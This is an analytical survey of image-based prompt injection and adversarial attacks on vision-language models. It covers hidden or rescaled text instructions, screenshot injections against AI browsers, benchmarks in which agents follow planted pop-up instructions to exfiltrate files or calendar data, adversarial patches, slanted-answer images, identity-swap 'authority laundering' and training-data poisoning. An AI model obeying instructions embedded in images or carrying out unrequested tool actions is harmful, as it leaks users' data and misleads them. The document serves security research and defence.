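Goodside's off-white text in 2023 was a single success. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such text works and how much less often it works when it is hidden. The researchers wrote instructions into photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo. An attempt succeeded if the model wrote a meaningless string chosen by the researchers instead of describing the photograph. Because a model's answers vary, they submitted each image five times.

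They first tested 12 wordings in bright purple letters, with no attempt to hide them. They then kept the colour and made the letters smaller. Finally, they used software to find uniform areas of each photograph, such as a pavement or a stretch of water, and matched the letters to the colours there.

| Appearance of the text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Bright purple, large | 73–100%, depending on the wording |
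| Bright purple, five smaller sizes | 0% at the smallest, 38% at the largest |
| Every pixel of the letters blended into the photograph | At most 10% |
| Each letter matched to its immediate surroundings | At most 25% |
| One muted colour for the whole text | 41% |
| One muted colour, wording adapted to the photograph | 64% |

The first row indicates that GPT-4-turbo usually obeyed text it could easily read. The other rows mostly reflect how hard the text was to read. Letters that blended in completely were hidden from the model as well as from people. Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that attackers must trade concealment for reliability, and that defenders can take advantage of this.

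The 64% is the best result from several combinations. The researchers judged from the images' appearance that people would overlook the text, and they report no test in which anyone looked for it. The sample was also small. In the letter-size test, they made 100 attempts per wording at each size, which at five attempts per image implies only about 20 photographs.

The larger problem is that no user question accompanied the photographs, so the text in the picture was the only specific request GPT-4-turbo received. The experiment could not show whether the model would follow that text instead of a user's request. Patel's 2023 demonstration was stronger in this respect because the user had asked for a description.

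GPT-4-turbo was also an old model when the paper appeared in March 2026. OpenAI had introduced it in November 2023, and GPT-5 had been available for about seven months. Nagaraja and colleagues expect their method to work on other models that read text in images, but they tested no others. Ding and colleagues found very different success rates on four commercial models, so one model's rate is weak evidence of another's.

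### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

An attacker can avoid the trade-off between concealment and reliability if the model receives a different version of the picture from the one the user sees. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this on commercial products in August 2025. Its *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show a legible instruction once the provider's software has shrunk them for the model.

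Suppose a program halves the width and height of a picture by keeping only the top left pixel of each two-by-two block. If the picture is 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, the model receives one million of its four million pixels. An attacker can control what the model sees by changing only those one million, which appear on the user's screen scattered among unchanged pixels. If the program shrinks the picture further and keeps one pixel in sixteen, the attacker has to control only about 6% of the picture's pixels.

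Most programs calculate each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x values are the old pixels, y is the new one, and the weights w add up to 1. In the example above, one weight is 1 and the other three are 0. If all four weights were 0.25, raising one old pixel by 100 would raise the new pixel by only 25, and the attacker would have to change more of the picture to get the same result. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, gives some of its 16 old pixels far more weight than others, and the attacker concentrates on those.

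Software libraries do these calculations slightly differently, so Trail of Bits had to work out which method each product used before making a picture for that product. An attacker who sends the same picture to everyone would therefore probably fail on many systems. The firm released Anamorpher, a tool that other researchers can use to create and inspect such pictures.

According to TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware*, the idea goes back to 2020, when researchers at TU Braunschweig, a German university, proposed that attackers could exploit the way machine learning systems resize pictures. Attacks of that period were aimed at older vision systems, which required every picture to be the same size. They could cause a wrong classification or corrupt a model's training data. With a language model, the scaled image can contain a written instruction for the model to follow.

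Trail of Bits succeeded against Google's Gemini website, the Gemini programming interface, the command-line program Gemini CLI, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Google's Vertex AI Studio (a workspace for developers, tested with Gemini as the underlying model). It also succeeded against Genspark, an AI agent service from another company. Vertex AI Studio showed its user the full-size picture while the model worked from the small one. The firm believes that many more systems are vulnerable, but it gives no success rates.

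The most serious result came from Gemini CLI, which lets developers use Gemini from a text window. The researchers connected it to Zapier, a service that links applications, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models access to tools. Zapier's default configuration switched on a "trust" setting in Gemini CLI, so Gemini CLI ran every tool call over that connection without asking the user. The program showed no preview when the user uploaded the prepared picture. The shrunken version contained instructions for Gemini to use Zapier, and data from the user's Google Calendar went to the attacker's email address.

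This is a harmful action through a tool, the third level of severity, and it required two weaknesses. The resizing hid the instruction, and the program sent the data without asking for approval. If it had asked, the user would have seen a request to email calendar entries to a stranger. Neither Trail of Bits nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*, a press report on the research, mentions a response from Google.

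Trail of Bits advises providers to stop shrinking pictures and to limit the dimensions of uploads instead. If a provider has to shrink pictures, it should show the user exactly what the model receives, even in command-line tools. The firm thinks switching to a less vulnerable resizing method is not enough. Above all, it recommends that text in a picture should never be able to start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation.

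Only the last of these measures would also help against text that was already visible in the original picture. A preview only helps if somebody looks at it, and nobody looks at the pictures an agent collects by itself. Some later products are less exposed to this attack, such as GPT-6 Astra, which rarely shrinks pictures by default. Trail of Bits did not list any OpenAI or Anthropic product among those it had attacked this way.

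### Agents that read the screen

An agent that works from screenshots captures them itself, so whatever is on the screen becomes part of its input. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib described an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

The Comet browser lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. Chaikin placed text on a page in a form too faint for a person to notice easily. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to its language model without separating it from the user's question. The model could then follow instructions in the hidden text to use the browser's tools. Chaikin and Sahib could not tell whether Comet used a separate text-recognition program, because Comet's code is not public. If it did, the words reached the model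 as ordinary text and the vision encoder had no part in the attack.

Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. The post shows that the attack worked, but it gives no success rate and does not say whether Perplexity had fixed the flaw. The post also reports that Fellou, another AI browser, resisted hidden instructions to some extent but followed visible text on a page that the user had only asked it to open, so attackers have little need to hide instructions when the user relies on the agent to read the page.

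Browsers' same-origin policy normally prevents a page on one site from reading data on another, but it does not help here because the agent itself moves between sites and uses the user's logged-in accounts. A forum comment could therefore lead to actions in the user's email or bank account. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers keep agents apart from ordinary browsing and that agents open websites or read emails only when the user explicitly asks.

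In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents follow an attacker's instructions on the screen. They built imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email program, with 306 test cases in total. The agents received ordinary tasks, such as finding the cheapest glasses or summarising the day's news. The attacker's instruction appeared in a pop-up on the first three sites and as a message or an email on the other two. One instruction was to find a file with bank details and use it to fill in a form. People would easily have noticed these instructions, but Cao and colleagues assumed that the user had left the agent to work alone.

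The tests covered two versions of Claude that controlled a whole computer inside a closed test environment, and six models that could use only a browser. Three language models decided by majority vote whether each agent had attempted the malicious task and whether it had succeeded. Their verdicts matched human judgements in 98% of cases for attempts and 95% for completion. The table gives the share of malicious tasks completed by five of the eight agents.

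| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, whole computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser only | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser only | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

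The paper's abstract gives maximum rates of 51% for agents that control a computer and 100% for those that use a browser. The percentages for Messenger imply that the 51% figure comes from only 13 test cases, each run three times.

The browser results are weak evidence about images because the malicious words were also in the code of each page, where an agent could read them as text. DeepSeek-V3 does not accept images, yet it completed at least three quarters of the malicious tasks on the first three sites. The two agents that controlled a whole computer are a better test because they worked from screenshots.

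Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's defences for the lower rates of these two agents. On Amazon, Sonnet 3.7 completed 32% of the malicious tasks with those defences and 100% in the browser framework without them. But the two groups had different tasks and read the page differently, so the defences may explain only part of the gap. On Messenger, the defended agent had the higher rate, at 46% compared with 17% for the other.

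On the sites with pop-ups, the newer Claude model was less safe than the older one. Sonnet 3.5 recognised the attack in about two thirds of cases on Booking.com and the BBC site, but Sonnet 3.7 recognised it in only 17% of cases on Booking.com. Sonnet 3.7 also attempted many tasks it didn't finish. On Booking.com, it attempted 59% and completed 37%. An unfinished attempt can still do damage, for instance if the agent uploads a private file but fails to delete the original. The open model UI-TARS was susceptible to the instructions but not capable enough to carry them out.

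The user's task strongly affected how often the agent attempted the malicious one. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 97% of cases when it had to reply to emails, but in only 17% when it had to summarise them. Cao and colleagues explain that an instruction to send something looks plausible to an agent whose job is to send replies. An attacker usually doesn't know what the agent is doing, but can guess that an agent reading email will often have to answer it.

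All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are not reliable estimates for the agents of late 2026. Ye and colleagues found low rates for most current models, but their hidden commands were text rather than images, so their results do not show how often current models follow commands in images.

Coding agents can also encounter instructions in image files, which code reviewers may skip. In July 2026, IT-Online reported that DeepKeep, which sells AI security products, claimed an image in a code repository had led coding models to add an administrator login that nobody had requested. IT-Online's report gives no success rates.

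### Screen images without readable words

Anyone who glances at the screen will notice a pop-up with an instruction. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) replaces the words with calculated pixel changes in one part of the screen, such as the desktop wallpaper or a picture in a social media post. The method belongs with the laboratory attacks on pixels, but it accounts for how an agent receives images in practice.

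Bailey and colleagues had fed altered pictures directly to a model and imagined the assistant that would carry out its commands. The agents that Aichberger and colleagues attacked have several more components. A program first finds the buttons and text on the screen and draws numbered boxes around them. Other software shrinks the screenshot to the size the model accepts. The model then writes its commands, and the agent executes them only if they have exactly the right format. In simplified form, the attacker has to

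maximise P(y | t, q(s + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε inside the patch and δᵢ = 0 elsewhere

where s is the screenshot with its numbered boxes, δ the change to the pixels, q the resizing step, t all the text the model receives, and y the complete malicious program. The patch must not overlap any of the boxes, and the change must not cause the first program to draw them differently. Because the gradient cannot pass through every resizing program, the researchers substituted a similar calculation through which it could.

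They report that the patches still worked with user requests and screen layouts that were not used to compute them, and when an agent encountered them during a harmless task. A filter that searches for suspicious text would not detect such a patch. But the attacker needs the weights of the agent's model, so poor transfer between models limits this attack too. It is most plausible against agents built on open models.

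### Pictures that make a model refuse

People can use the same technique to stop models from analysing their photographs. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) presents ImageProtector, a method for altering personal pictures before posting them online. It is meant to stop people from using open models to extract names, locations and other private details from large numbers of photographs. When someone asks a model about a protected picture, the model replies that it cannot help. Like the screen patches, ImageProtector uses calculated pixel changes and adds no readable words.

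The owner of a picture cannot know what a stranger will ask about it, so ImageProtector uses a language model to write likely questions and searches for one change to the picture that makes a refusal probable for all of them. Shao and colleagues tested it on six open models and four collections of pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. The models refused on average 95% of questions when the owner had anticipated the exact question, 91% when the owner had prepared with similar questions, and 86% with only general ones. LLaVA-1.5 refused no questions about the unaltered pictures.

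Protection is slow to compute. With general questions, one picture took about 46 minutes on a graphics chip for LLaVA-1.5 alone. The owner also needs white-box access to each model the picture is meant to resist. A single change computed for three models at once made them refuse 90%, 80% and 80% of the time, but the test used only ten pairs of pictures and questions. Shao and colleagues do not claim protection against closed models such as ChatGPT. The protection also weakens in long conversations. When they repeated a question over several rounds, the refusal rate for pictures prepared with general questions fell from 88% to about 70%.

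A determined stranger can also remove the protection. Adding random noise to the pictures cut the refusal rate from over 90% to almost zero, while the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92% to about 80%. Running the pictures once through DiffPure, which cleans them with an image-generating model, brought the refusal rate below 20% and accuracy to 82%. Training the model on altered pictures was less effective and left the refusal rate at around 60% after three rounds.

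Shao and colleagues count the loss of accuracy as an advantage of their method. It would matter to a company that wants reliable answers, but someone searching thousands of photographs for home addresses could probably accept slightly more errors. The fragility also affects attackers who use calculated pixels. If light noise can remove a hidden request to refuse, it may also remove a hidden command to leak data, with a similar loss of accuracy.

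## Experiments on false and slanted answers

A person who asks about a photograph and gets a refusal or an advertisement can tell that something has gone wrong. To mislead that person, an attacker needs an answer that fits the question and sounds reasonable. Researchers have tried two ways of producing such answers. Self-interpreting images slant what the model writes about a picture but leave it able to recognise what the picture shows. Authority laundering makes the model mistake the picture for a different one, so its answer is consistent with what it recognises but false.

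### Self-interpreting images

In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed LLaVA a photograph of armed men standing in a row and asked who they were. With the unaltered photograph, the model described a group of men, probably soldiers, and said it could not tell what they were fighting for. One set of pixel changes made it call them a liberation army fighting for freedom, and another made it call them terrorists, probably members of the Taliban.

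The attack has to meet two conditions at once. If y is the model's answer to the question t about the altered picture x′, and z is the slant the attacker wants, the attacker needs

α(y, z) = 1 and β(t, x′, y) = 1

Here α equals 1 if the answer has the slant, and β equals 1 if the answer is a suitable reply to that question about that picture. Most earlier attacks met only the first condition. A picture computed to force one exact sentence makes the model give that sentence whatever the user asks, and a jailbreak picture may make it produce abuse unrelated to the question.

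The method adapts the soft prompt, a way of steering language models. Instead of writing an instruction in words, a developer places a few learned vectors in front of the user's text. These vectors correspond to no particular words, but the model responds to them as it would to an instruction. An outsider can't send vectors to a chatbot directly but can send an image, which the model converts into vectors in the same sequence as those for the text. The attacker adjusts the pixels until the image's vectors act like a standing instruction to "talk with a positive spin". In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the model wrote the injected instruction out. Here it doesn't, so the user can notice only the slant in its answers.

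Because the attacker does not know what the user will ask, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 100 likely questions about each picture and answer them with the desired slant. They used 40 of these pairs to compute the pixel changes, with white-box access to the model, and tested the picture on the other 60. They repeated this for 15 photographs and 12 goals on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, allowing changes of up to 32/255.

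The first figure in the table is the share of answers with the desired property when the picture was unaltered, and the second is the share when it was altered. The figure in brackets is the share when the picture was unaltered and the instruction was typed out, which a real attacker could not do.

| Desired property | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18% → 44% (61%) | 13% → 41% (68%) | 11% → 43% (36%) |
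| Negative tone | 16% → 33% (16%) | 3% → 5% (25%) | 26% → 18% (2%) |
| Republican slant | 0% → 45% (22%) | 0% → 18% (27%) | 0% → 27% (13%) |
| Democratic slant | 0% → 38% (15%) | 0% → 15% (37%) | 0% → 37% (10%) |
| Promotion of an investment scheme | 0% → 51% (36%) | 0% → 33% (9%) | 0% → 49% (1%) |
| Attacker's web link | 0% → 22% (11%) | 0% → 25% (9%) | 0% → 31% (1%) |

The slant usually appeared in fewer than half of the answers. The hidden instruction to be negative rarely worked on LLaVA and made a negative tone less common on InstructBLIP. The paper describes all 12 hidden instructions as comparable to typed ones, which overstates the results for some of them, such as a positive tone on LLaVA. For two of the other goals, answering in English and answering formally, the models already did so almost every time without the attack.

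In many cases, the altered image worked better than a typed instruction. LLaVA answered in Spanish 1% of the time when the instruction was typed and 21% of the time when it was hidden in the pixels. The researchers suspect that training on image descriptions had suppressed some of the underlying language model's abilities and that the altered images recovered them.

To check the second condition, they asked ChatGPT whether each answer was relevant to the question and the picture. It judged about 96% of the answers relevant, but none of the answers produced by a jailbreak picture. However, a relevant answer may still fail to deceive. When someone asked what the colour of a red apple represented, the picture with a Democratic slant made LLaVA reply that it stood for "the redistribution of wealth". That answers the question, but many readers would find it strange.

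The attack weakened when the researchers made smaller, less visible changes to the pictures. On MiniGPT-4, halving the permitted change to 16/255 cut positive answers from 44% to 26%, not far above the 18% for unaltered pictures. Pictures computed on MiniGPT-4 raised positive answers on LLaVA from 13% to 47%, but they failed on GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the test. There, positive answers fell from 28% to 23%, negative answers stayed at about 5%, and only neutral answers became more common. The results on open models overstate how well a typical picture works, because the researchers computed ten versions of each picture and reported the most successful one for each model. The experiment therefore shows a risk for products built on open models, but it gives little reason to expect the same pictures to slant the answers of ChatGPT or Claude.

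### A true answer about the wrong picture

Authority laundering avoids this obstacle because it requires no hidden instruction. Suppose a seller alters a photograph of one medicine so that a model identifies it as another. A customer sees the first medicine in the photograph and asks the model whether it is safe. The model answers correctly about the second medicine, and the customer wrongly applies that answer to the first.

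Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues stress in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) that the model remains honest and helpful throughout. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to resist instructions from strangers, but this training doesn't apply here because the request is harmless and the picture contains no instruction. A model's good reputation even helps the attacker, since people wouldn't be misled by a model they didn't trust.

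They computed the pixel changes on publicly available CLIP encoders and usually allowed changes of up to 8/255. They had only black-box access to the commercial models they attacked, so they relied on the changes transferring from CLIP to those models. They deliberately used a basic technique about ten years old to find out how little skill an attacker would need.

To find the most such attacks could achieve, the researchers imagined an attacker with complete control over what the model perceives. This attacker, which they call a perception oracle, shows one picture to the user and an entirely different one to the model. Even a perception oracle cannot get the model to make certain false statements.

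Their example concerns Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which answers questions publicly on the social network X. The attacker wants Grok to spread a rumour that Musk has died. The user sees a headline reporting the death of a famous billionaire, while Grok perceives a portrait of Musk. If the user asks who died today, the attack fails because no picture would make "Elon Musk" an honest answer, and Grok can look up current news, find no report of such a death and reject the story.

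The attacker then asks a vaguer question, "who is it?" Grok identifies the man in the portrait as Elon Musk, which is true of the picture it perceives. Anyone who reads that answer under the headline will take it as confirmation that Musk is dead, although Grok did not mention a death.

Whether this rumour can spread therefore depends on the wording of the question. On X, the attacker can post both the picture and the question, and other people can read the reply. If a stranger asks the question, the attacker has to predict it, which is often possible for a medicine or a product. Being able to search the news also protects a model better against false claims about recent events than against wrong answers about what an object is.

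### Eight photographs of historical events

To test whether altered images could cause false fact-checks, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the first moon landing, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the selection of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz-Birkenau and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. They altered each photograph to move its embedding towards that of the words "fake news". They asked six models to verify each altered photograph five times, which gave 40 answers per model, and used GPT-4o-mini to count the answers that declared the event fake.

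| Model | Answers of "fake" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 27 of 40 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27 of 40 | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |

According to the paper's text, the attack fooled every model except Claude in most cases, but the figure for Qwen is just under half. Every model answered "fake" at least once for seven of the eight photographs, so Claude's 15 wrong answers must have been spread over at least seven photographs, with an average of about two wrong answers in five. A person who asked Claude twice about the same photograph could easily have received opposite answers and become suspicious. But on a social network, many people may ask about the same picture, and anyone who receives the false answer can share it.

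The percentages are rough because they come from only eight photographs. The results also omit rates for the unaltered photographs, which would have shown how often the models call the moon landing a fabrication without an attack, though this is probably rare.

It is also unclear why the models answered as they did. ChatGPT said the moon landing image "appears altered / synthetic", which is true of the altered file. In a separate test, the researchers showed Claude, Grok and ChatGPT an original portrait next to its altered version. The models took them for different people, but they noticed the noise and could tell which portrait had been manipulated. Some of the "fake" answers may therefore be due to visible noise rather than a resemblance to the words "fake news". The researchers could have checked this by altering the same photographs equally strongly towards something unrelated. Either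 way, the answer misleads a user who asked whether the event happened.

### Medicines, faces and products

The most consistent result involved Roaccutane, a treatment for severe acne that can cause major birth defects. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered a photograph of the medicine to resemble a prenatal supplement, and five of the six models they tested said in all five attempts that it was safe to take during pregnancy. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine and gave a warning. A related Google model had done worst on the historical photographs, so a model's result on one kind of picture is a poor guide to its result on another.

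The reverse swap also worked. When the researchers altered a picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller, to resemble Roaccutane, Grok warned that the drug could severely harm the baby. In two other demonstrations, Grok described a death cap, one of the world's most poisonous mushrooms, as edible and gave a recipe for a pufferfish it had mistaken for a rockfish. The paper gives no success rates for these two demonstrations, so they show only that such answers are possible.

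The researchers tested mistaken identity on a larger scale. They took photographs of ten public figures and altered each photograph towards each of the other nine people, which gave 90 pictures. They asked four models who was in each picture, leaving out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because these decline to identify people.

| Model | Named the person the attacker had chosen | Failed to name the person in the photograph |
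|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

As in other experiments, hiding what a picture showed was much easier than replacing it with something the attacker chose. The rate of naming the chosen person dropped almost to zero on all four models when the researchers halved the permitted change to 4/255. The rate was higher when both people were of the same sex. It also varied with race, but the groups contained at most three people, too few to support a conclusion.

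Misidentifying someone in a news story does more harm when the story is damaging. The researchers altered a screenshot of a news report about an arrest for drug dealing to make models see Musk in it. Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named him as the subject of the report in all five attempts, while GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to name anyone. But when the researchers repeated the test with a report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, GPT and Claude both named Musk every time, even though the headline gave the actor's name. The researchers suggest that the criminal subject of the first report had triggered the refusals.

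Google's reverse image search, which finds pictures similar to one the user supplies, returned results about Musk when given an altered photograph of Donald Trump. An agent that uses such a search to check its identification of an altered picture can therefore get the same wrong answer from a second source.

An attacker can slant shopping advice without making a model say anything false about a person or event. The researchers showed the models a watch that sold for $50 and a Casio that sold for $440, and every model recommended the Casio. After they altered the image of the $50 watch to resemble a $10,000 Rolex, every model recommended the $50 watch. They also placed an image of a toy watch made of candy, altered to resemble an Apple Watch, in a screenshot of Amazon search results. OpenAI's Atlas browser recommended it as "more premium" than its competitors. A seller has a clear motive for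 such an attack, controls the product picture and can predict the question. The attack still has to succeed despite the price, brand name, customer reviews and other information that a shop displays.

The same method got prohibited pictures past automated content moderation in most attempts, because the systems interpreted them differently from how a person would.

### Where the swap fails

Readable text is the main obstacle to authority laundering. When Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered only the photograph in a news screenshot and left the words alone, the attack failed on every model. It worked when they altered the whole screenshot, but failed again when the user asked what the article said about the person, because that question directed the model to the headline, where it found the right name. Medicine boxes also carry large print, and misleading the models about them took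 changes of up to 32/255, four times the usual limit. Many pictures that people want checked, such as screenshots of posts, charts and documents, consist mostly of text.

Models give text so much weight that it can also mislead them about a picture nobody has altered. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 920 questions about photographs, all of which every model had first answered correctly. They then sent each model one message arguing for a wrong answer, for example by claiming expertise in image analysis. Average accuracy fell from 100% to about 52%. GPT-4o-mini kept 16% of its correct answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 85%. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and newer models may do better. Still, an attacker who can write a caption or comment next to a picture may be able to mislead a model without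 altering the picture.

Long answers can reveal that an image has been altered. After the researchers altered a picture of worn-out, unbranded shoes so that models would see Nike Air Jordans, Grok recommended the shoes over new ones but praised their "Air Jordan styling". Grok also named Roaccutane when asked an open question about the altered Tylenol box, but when asked for a one-sentence answer, it gave the false warning without the name. The researchers suggest that systems should make models explain their reasoning, so that attentive users can notice such contradictions.

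People do not always use explanations that way. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested several aids for people checking facts that an AI system had extracted from documents. Explanations written by a language model led participants to trust the system too much and made them less likely to detect its errors. The task involved no images, and a brand name that contradicts a photograph may be easier to spot than an error in extracted data. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a longer answer protects most readers.

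Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues acknowledge that even small pixel changes can leave noticeable patterns, especially in high-resolution pictures. But they argue that an attacker doesn't need to fool everyone, since a seller profits even if only some customers buy the worse product.

The researchers chose the original pictures and the intended misreadings by hand. They say they did not select only successes, and the 90 identity pairings support this claim because they cover every combination of the ten people. The eight historical photographs and the product examples offer no similar check. A real attacker, however, can try many versions in private and publish only one that works, which is why the researchers call their rates lower bounds. The rates may therefore overstate how often the attack works on a randomly chosen picture and still understate what a patient attacker could achieve.

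### Tests on newer models

Developers replace models every few months, so an attack that worked on GPT 5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 might fail on their successors. Tests on newer models have not shown that the weakness is gone. These tests measure whether a model describes an altered picture as something else, the step that authority laundering depends on, but they do not include fact-checking tasks.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, report an average success rate of 77% on ten leading commercial models. Such rates depend heavily on the attack. With the same public encoders, the older M-Attack succeeded on GPT-5.4 in 29% of attempts and their own method in 77%. A new model's resistance to an older attack is therefore weak evidence that developers have solved the problem. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help and could strengthen the attack. This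 makes sense if the model misidentifies an object before it starts reasoning, because it then reasons about the wrong object.

A month later, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reported that an extended version of the team's earlier FOA method outperformed other transfer attacks on both open and commercial models. The examples include altered pictures that look like the originals to a person but that commercial models describe as something else.

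Most such tests send pictures through a programming interface, where a product's own processing might not apply. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes five chosen examples from the ordinary browser versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one, all three described an altered picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. The examples come with no success rate, but they show that altered pictures can still fool the versions ordinary users see.

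### Whether people believe the answers

The studies by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues and by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues counted what models wrote, but did not measure whether anyone came to believe a false or slanted answer. Evidence about belief has to come from general research on AI fact-checks, most of which concerns written claims and involves no attack.

Many people ask for such checks. *@Grok Is This True?*, a preprint by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests on X to Grok and a rival bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. *Fact-check?* (2026) gives a later count of 1,555,275 for the same period and adds that some users tag the bot only to mock the person who posted. Requests also follow dramatic pictures. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran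 war* (2025) describes people turning to Grok while fake footage of strikes circulated, and The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that users who tried to verify claims during the fighting between India and Pakistan encountered more falsehoods.

The preprint also reports an experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, in which AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' reactions depended on their political party when they knew that a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A false answer from Grok might therefore persuade some groups far more than others.

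This trust has some basis. *Fact-check?* reports that on 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that models were better than young adults at this task but worse at knowing how certain to be. As such systems improve, people have more reason to rely on them, and attackers gain more by deceiving the systems. Indicator, an online publication that tracks fact-checking requests to Grok, accepts that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many cases but advises against trusting it for a single check of conflict imagery.

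Studies in which the AI gives only correct answers can't show how people respond to wrong ones. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants held their beliefs more strongly after reading an AI fact-check, but every check was correct. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) included incorrect checks. It showed 2,159 people in the United States 40 political headlines, half of them false, each with a picture. Fact-checks from the ChatGPT of that time could make participants worse at telling true headlines from false ones. This is the closest evidence that a mistaken AI verdict can damage people's judgement, although the model made its mistakes without being attacked and was judging the headlines rather than the pictures.

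It is less clear that the authority of AI is what persuades people. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines conversations in which a language model argued people out of conspiracy beliefs. The effect was about as large when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, and it was also large among people with little trust in AI. If people are persuaded mainly by the arguments, a chatbot that answers only "fake" may persuade fewer people than the term "authority laundering" suggests. But general distrust of AI would then offer little protection against a false answer backed by plausible reasons.

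In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents had seen inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, yet their views of AI reliability were mixed and slightly positive overall. Such experience might make people check a surprising answer, but it gives them no particular reason to suspect the image.

The effect of a false answer depends on how many people see it, as well as on whether they believe it. *Asking Grok* (2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X. Grok's replies often reached only small audiences, and the posts people asked about overlapped little with those that received Community Notes, which are corrections that X's users write. Other accounts would usually have to spread a false reply for it to mislead many people.

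## Experiments on poisoned image collections and on spread between agents

An altered picture that misleads one user doesn't affect another unless that person also shows it to a model. To mislead many people with one picture, an attacker could plant it in material that a model learns from or searches, which is called poisoning, or get AI agents to pass it to one another. Researchers have tried both in the laboratory.

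### False associations learned in training

Developers often build a vision-language model from already trained parts, then fine-tune it (train it further) on a smaller set of pictures with matching texts. Some of this material comes from the web or from outside contributors. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) showed that a few dozen altered pictures in such a set can change a model's answers about ordinary photographs.

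Suppose an attacker wants a model to mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. The attacker takes a photograph of Biden with a caption that names him, so anyone who checks the pair finds that picture and text match. But small pixel changes have given the photograph almost the same embedding as a photograph of Trump. If F is the vision encoder, x_d the photograph of Biden and x_o the photograph of Trump, the attacker looks for an altered picture x_p that will

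minimise ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖, with |x_p − x_d| ≤ ε for every value

During fine-tuning, the model learns to connect the name "Joe Biden" with the numbers that the encoder produces for images of Trump. When a user later uploads an unaltered photograph of Trump, the model identifies him as Biden.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 ordinary image-text pairs plus up to 200 poisoned ones, then tested it on photographs it had not seen. With 30 poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With about 50, or 1.4% of the set, the model identified Trump as Biden in over 95% of cases and mistook a car's check-engine light for its low-fuel light in over 80%. Its scores on two standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would not detect the attack.

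Xu and colleagues also trained the model to argue for false descriptions. They paired altered pictures of nutritious meals with texts about protein and vitamins, and the model then described junk food as healthy. In a similar test, it described video games as good for children's physical health, but the unpoisoned model had already done so for about half of the pictures. Human raters found the poisoned model's answers coherent and mostly relevant to the pictures. Xu and colleagues claim that such answers reshape users' perceptions, but they did not ask the raters whether they had come to believe the answers.

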